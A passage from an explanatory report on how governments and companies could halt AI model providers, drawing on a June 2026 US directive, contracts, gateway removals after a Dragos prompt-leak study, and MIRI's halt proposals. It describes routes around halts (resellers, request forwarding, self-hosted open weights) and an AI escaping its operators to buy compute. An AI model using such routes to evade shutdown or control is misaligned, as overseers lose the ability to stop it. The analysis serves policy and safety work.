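If the halted provider carried 40 percent of the load, the remaining providers could serve 69 of every 100 requests, leaving 31 unserved. Suppose they add enough capacity to serve 2 more each week. The table also shows what happens if users send 10 fewer requests and if half of the halted provider's computers, including its own 15 percent headroom, switch to other models.

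| What changes besides the new capacity | Requests initially unserved | Time until everyone is served |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 16 weeks |
| Users send 10 fewer requests | 21 | 11 weeks |
| Half the halted provider's computers switch | 8 | 4 weeks |
| Both | 0 | None, once both changes have happened |

If nothing else changed, about 26% of requests would still go unanswered after 18 days. Reusing the halted provider's idle computers would reduce that share the most. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already serve models from several labs, so they could use some of those computers to run another lab's model, although engineers might have to adapt it to different chips.

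Rented computers might be slower to change hands. Either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, so a rival might have to wait about three months for that capacity unless Anthropic released it sooner. The agreements also indicate roughly how quickly a lab can expand, since Anthropic signed them in May 2026 and the capacity was due to increase over May and June.

Some users would also take weeks to move. After drone strikes damaged Amazon's data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, the business software company Salesforce took three weeks and five days to move user data to Sweden, according to IncidentHub's *H1 2026 Cloud SaaS Reliability Report* (2026). Individuals may adapt faster, but with some disruption. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed knowledge workers through four days without language models and found gaps in their usual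 ways of working.

A shortage would therefore limit total AI use most in the first weeks of a halt. A government might welcome that if it wanted more time to deal with a general danger. But if it wanted only to remove one defective model, the shortage would harm the customers of every other provider.

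## Making a halt hold across gateways, clouds and resellers

In June 2026, one letter to Anthropic was enough to remove Fable 5 from every known host, because Anthropic complied and the hosts followed. Stopping people from moving to other models as well would require many more companies to act, and on some routes no company can block anything.

### The lab and its cloud hosts

A lab can switch off any copy of its model that it runs itself, but it has to ask the cloud company to switch off copies that the company runs, as Anthropic does on Bedrock. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI has to do the same on Azure, where Microsoft runs OpenAI's models.

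According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Azure's computers. Fable and Mythos run on Anthropic's infrastructure, even for customers who sign in and pay through Microsoft. Amazon's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of Claude, but Amazon as the seller of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba.

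| Model and cloud | Who runs it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable and Mythos on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, on its own infrastructure | Anthropic; Microsoft could close the route through Azure |
| Some other Claude models on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, on Azure's computers | Anthropic or Microsoft |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon, at Anthropic's request or by its own decision |
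| Qwen on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon |

Bedrock customers who use Claude accept Anthropic's commercial terms. The version dated August 2025 lets Anthropic suspend a customer immediately if it believes that the law forbids the service, that the customer has broken certain rules, or that the service is under attack or at risk. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end the contract without cause.

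These terms work better for a government order than for a lab's own decision that its model has become dangerous, because danger to the public is not among the listed grounds for immediate suspension. The lab could still suspend service immediately and handle any dispute afterwards, since the terms exclude claims for lost profits and cap most other claims at 12 months' fees.

Amazon's contract (AWS, 2026) lets it cut off a function or a customer quickly. Amazon normally promises customers 12 months' notice before discontinuing an important function they use, but not in an emergency or when it has to comply with the law. It can also close a customer's account immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which seems to include requests that fall short of a formal order.

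The contracts therefore allow a halt within hours, and in June the process took about that long. But stopping every host would not prevent someone who had stolen the model's parameters from running it, or the lab from using it internally. The June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, but not its American employees.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) separate restrictions on training a model, modifying it after training, and running it (inference). Switching off an API restricts only the inference that customers pay for. The lab could still use the withdrawn model to help build the next one, which matters if the danger comes from the lab's own research.

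### Commercial gateways

A commercial gateway can block a provider or a model for all its customers at once, because every request passes through its servers. OpenRouter blocked three providers this way in November 2026, because of stolen data rather than a dangerous model.

The security company Dragos spent months testing how AI services handle customers' prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos planted marked text in two million prompts and found that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen and privacy settings had been ignored. Each prompt contained a unique web link and keys to an empty Amazon account. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use those keys, so any attempt to use them meant that someone had read a prompt, and the key identified which one.

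*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the keys they contained within hours. None of the three providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them.

Dragos published its findings on November 19. Three days later, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that OpenRouter had removed three providers and withdrawn zero data retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's offering of one model, and ZDR status means that the provider promises not to keep prompts and answers. As a precaution, OpenRouter included some endpoints that the researchers had not flagged, and it said it would restore them only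 after checks.

This is good evidence that a gateway can drop suppliers quickly, though OpenRouter had been working with the researchers and may have had more than three days. Finding the problem took much longer. Attackers had been stealing from one provider for about four months before the public heard of it. In a halt, a gateway could remove a named host within days of an order but might take months to notice one that was secretly ignoring the halt.

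The removals were also small. *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) reports that OpenRouter has more than 80 providers, so the three it removed made up less than 4 percent. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter had not named the three as of December 1, so outsiders cannot tell how much traffic they carried. A gateway would lose far more business by removing a major lab, and it might resist doing so unless the law required it.

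Failover would have automatically switched most customers from a removed provider to another. Customers who allow only ZDR endpoints had fewer substitutes, because they lost the 125 endpoints even where the provider stayed on OpenRouter.

A provider removed from one gateway can still sell directly or through another gateway. It may also get requests indirectly, because some hosts forward them to other companies. Dragos found a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest reseller, who can then record it. If OpenRouter blocked host A but host B forwarded requests to it, the block would fail without OpenRouter's customers noticing. OpenRouter says it is now examining network paths for this kind of forwarding.

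A host's promise not to collect or retain data is weak evidence that it doesn't. One Chinese lab's systems opened the links in more than half the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. MiniMax separately acknowledged that its security monitoring had stored and opened links from some forwarded requests. It said it had stopped doing this on the routes it had confirmed and had found no sign that the prompts themselves had reached third parties.

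### Gateway software that customers run

OpenRouter could drop three providers for everyone because it runs the servers and normally owns the accounts behind them. LiteLLM's developers don't run the servers or own the accounts for a firm that installs their software.

If a government told OpenRouter and LiteLLM to block host A, OpenRouter would change a setting on its own servers, and the next request from any customer would go elsewhere. LiteLLM's developers could publish a new version without host A, but firms that kept the old version would be unaffected. A firm could also edit the code or write a few lines to contact host A directly. Resellers that use One API or New API could do the same, and would have a much stronger reason to.

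Host A can still refuse the requests, so control over this route comes back to the provider and the account.

The law can also put a duty on the company using the model. In June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that export rules might cover requests that a company's internal tools or agents send automatically. It advised companies to check their routing rules, fallback lists and alternative model names for the restricted models, and to record when they switched and to what.

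That could work for a bank with a legal department. It would take days or weeks because each firm has to inspect its own systems, and a criminal group would ignore it. Greenberg Traurig also told companies to check whether any supplier might keep routing requests to a suspended model unless the customer stepped in.

### Payment and identity checks

A lab or cloud can refuse a customer within minutes if their card or documents fail a check. This works best against people with one account and few alternatives. Resold access to Claude stayed cheap after Anthropic introduced photo checks, and Qian reports that suppliers can set up a replacement within hours of a ban.

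Payment companies see only part of a resale, because the buyer pays the reseller in yuan and the reseller or its supplier pays Anthropic with a foreign card. To connect the two payments, someone would need records from both payment systems and from the reseller. A payment company can still close the account of a reseller that investigators have identified.

Identity checks could let a provider halt a model for only some users. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality in June, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans. That would have spared many customers the outage, but it would also have left working accounts for resellers to buy or steal. A government that wants the model unavailable to everyone should therefore not treat better identity checks as a substitute for a full withdrawal.

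Checks may be more useful where people rent computers. Someone who loses access to a hosted model could rent machines and run an open-weight model on them. Barnett and colleagues suggest strong identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms to stop an AI system that has escaped its operators from buying more computing power. The same checks could identify someone renting machines to get around a halt, but not someone who already owns the machines.

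### Hosts of open-weight models

No lab can recall an open-weight model, so a government that wanted to halt one would have to reach every host and the websites that distribute the weights. It could probably stop large hosts in its own country within days, but hosts elsewhere could continue unless their governments joined in.

Even then, people could run copies of open-weight models at home or in an office, using free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp, with no account that anyone can close. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for this costs $6,950. Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work, so the cost and effort would keep many ordinary users away, though not a well-funded group.

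Only controls on chips could reach many of these copies. Barnett and colleagues rated 35 possible measures in July 2025 by how ready the technology was, and gave 15 of them the highest rating, 12 the middle one and 8 the lowest. Their ratings for the measures that matter most here differ sharply:

| Measure | Readiness | What would still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the release of open-weight models | High | Models already published |
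| Monitoring or restricting use at data centres | High | Data centres nobody has found, and private computers |
| Controls inside the chips themselves | Low | Older chips without the controls |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low | Existing machines outside the scheme |

A high rating means only that no technical obstacle remains. Governments would still have to agree to inspect data centres and limit open releases, and labs that benefit from publishing their weights would have reason to object.

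### Legal powers over one lab

The United States has used export controls once to halt a model, in a June directive that Greenberg Traurig describes as the first known use of these powers to regulate a particular frontier model.

An export order is a fast but awkward way to halt AI. It covers foreign nationals, so it leads to a full withdrawal only if the lab cannot tell which users are foreign. The government could presumably send the same letter to several American labs on one day, and most of them would probably face the same problem as Anthropic. But US export rules generally exclude technology that is already public, so they would not cover published weights. The rules also give Washington little control over a Chinese lab that serves its own models from China.

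The European Union's power is slower and more explicit. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a lab to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. If the lab refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the lab has a right to be heard first.

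A withdrawal under the AI Act would cover only the EU market. A lab that complied could still serve the rest of the world, so European firms might get around the withdrawal through foreign subsidiaries or resellers, as with other regional bans. The Commission could deal with several labs in parallel, but Article 93 doesn't let it halt the whole industry with a single measure.

### Proposals to halt every frontier provider

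No country has a law designed to halt all frontier providers at once. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, comes close. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argued that the ban would cover systems people already use. The bill has not become law, and a US statute would not bind hosts in other countries.

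Barnett and colleagues compare five more detailed plans. They devised the first two in the table themselves.

| Plan | Main measure | Likely effect on models already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Last-minute Wake-up | An emergency response, followed by worldwide monitoring of AI chips | Could shut chips off or allow only approved work |
| Chip Production Moratorium | No production of new AI chips | Leaves them running |
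| A Narrow Path | A treaty, licences based on computing power, and bans on certain capabilities | Some might need a safety case to continue |
| Keep the Future Human | Limits on the computing used to create AI, enforced through hardware | Small, apart from greater legal liability |
| Superintelligence Strategy | Threats of sabotage between states, and tight control of chips and model weights | Small; the threats are aimed at new development |

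Only the first plan starts with an emergency in which dangerous models are already running. The others are mainly meant to stop anyone from building such models, and would be little help to a government that had to stop hosted models within a day.

In an emergency, Barnett and colleagues think it would be fairly simple to shut down a system that exists only in data centres, but they are much less sure about one that has spread to personal computers. They list options for further research, including shutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, but do not know whether any of these would work. Such measures could easily do more harm than most of the misuse described so far, so they would make sense only against an extreme threat.

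A multi-provider halt that stopped short of this would probably need these steps:

1. Governments name the models or level of capability that must stop.
2. The labs and cloud companies switch off their copies, within hours.
3. Commercial gateways remove any host that has not complied, within days.
4. Cloud companies look for customers who are running banned open-weight models on rented machines, which could take weeks.
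5. Other countries' governments take the same steps, if they agree to.

After the second step, the halt would cover most ordinary users, because they depend on hosted models. The later steps deal with smaller groups who are increasingly determined to continue.

### Whether halting one provider makes things worse

No government has a ready way to halt every provider, so the practical choice is often to halt one or none. Opponents of halting only one argue that its users will move to a model with weaker safeguards. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic made a related point about regulation in the filing for its stock-market listing, warning that tighter rules in Western countries could help competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster.

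Supporters reply that a halt still removes the most capable model, and that a weaker substitute can do less damage even if it refuses fewer requests. Either argument can be right, depending on the case. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 harmful requests.

| Model that receives the requests | Get past the safeguards | Then succeed | Successful misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, safeguards working | 10 | 50% | 5 |
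| Strong model, safeguards broken | 600 | 50% | 300 |
| Slightly weaker model, few safeguards | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| Much weaker model, few safeguards | 500 | 0.4% | 2 |

If the strong model's safeguards work, halting it and sending everyone to the slightly weaker model raises the number of successful misuses from 5 to 200, but if someone has already broken the safeguards, the same halt cuts the number from 300 to 200. Moving everyone to the much weaker model helps in both cases. The decision depends on how well the safeguards are holding and how far behind the alternatives are. Anthropic and the government disagreed about both points in June.

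The displacement argument also assumes that people sending harmful requests had not already compared models. A careful attacker who would do better with the less guarded model would already be using it before the halt, so withdrawing the guarded model would not make that attacker more dangerous. The risk comes from people who had stayed with the guarded model out of habit, or who had failed there and not yet tried another. Failover adds to this group because a program can move people's requests to a less guarded model without their choosing it.

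If nobody used the time gained by a halt, the same risk would return with the model. During the 18 days of the June halt, Anthropic built filters that blocked the reported technique. A company could use a similar period to repair software flaws that the halted model was good at finding.

Barnett and colleagues also want a halt to gain time, but their plans involve controls across many countries, so their argument gives less support to stopping a single lab. If a rival is three months behind, it could match the halted model in three months, and the halt would have delayed the dangerous capability by no more than that.

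A separate complaint is that a single halt punishes the lab that complies. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that its position on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also warned of lost revenue, business disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

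Companies list every serious risk they can think of in these filings, so the warnings don't show that the damage occurred. Anthropic gained business customers in the US during the June halt, according to Ramp's data. A longer halt of the whole lab would do far more damage, and other labs might respond by telling the government less about their models' weaknesses. Applying one published test to every lab would give them less reason to withhold that information. It would also answer part of the displacement argument, because rivals with the same dangerous capability would have to stop too.

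### Objections to wider controls

Wider controls give a few people the power to switch off tools that millions depend on. The June order shows why this worries critics. Amazon, whose researchers supplied the finding that led to the order, owns part of Anthropic but also sells competing models. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon may have been genuinely alarmed, and some reports suggest it went to Anthropic first, but more cynical analysts pointed to its interest in Anthropic's competitors.

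Barnett and colleagues accept that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI. They reply that limited oversight now could prevent the need for much more intrusive controls after dangerous AI is released, when regulating it may even be impossible. This is a fair argument for acting early, but it leaves open who should decide and who can overrule them. A time limit on each halt order, a test by someone with no commercial interest and a quick appeal to a court would better address the concern about government authority. The tests and appeals would slow the halt unless they came after the shutdown.

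A halt could also disrupt essential services. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages could be in trouble within an hour, and the remaining providers may not have the capacity to serve it. Governments could exempt such users, as the US government did in effect when it let selected organisations regain access to Mythos 5 before anyone else. Barnett and colleagues call this "structured access", meaning controlled access for a limited group, and consider the technology ready.

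Every exemption leaves a working account that someone could steal. Suppose 500 hospitals and utilities keep access, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per month of having its key stolen. The chance that at least one key is stolen in a given month is about 39 percent. With 50 organisations, it is about 5 percent. A government facing an extreme danger might therefore exempt only services with no other way to operate, and make the rest switch to older models or manual work.

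Controls will also wrongly block some people. The fingerprinting test for resellers gave false alarms in 3 percent of trials. At that rate, a gateway testing 80 honest hosts would wrongly flag two or three. OpenRouter's precautionary removals in November may also have affected honest providers, although those providers lost only their ZDR status and can regain it by passing the checks.

Gateways could limit this damage by repeating a test before they remove a host and offering a fast review afterwards. Customers would still bear most of the losses from a mistake. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock exclude liability for losses from a suspension that the terms permit, and Amazon's agreement limits its liability for unavailable services to service credits. A firm that lost a week's work to a mistaken halt would probably recover little from either company, so a government that wanted to compensate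 such firms would have to pay them itself or change the law.
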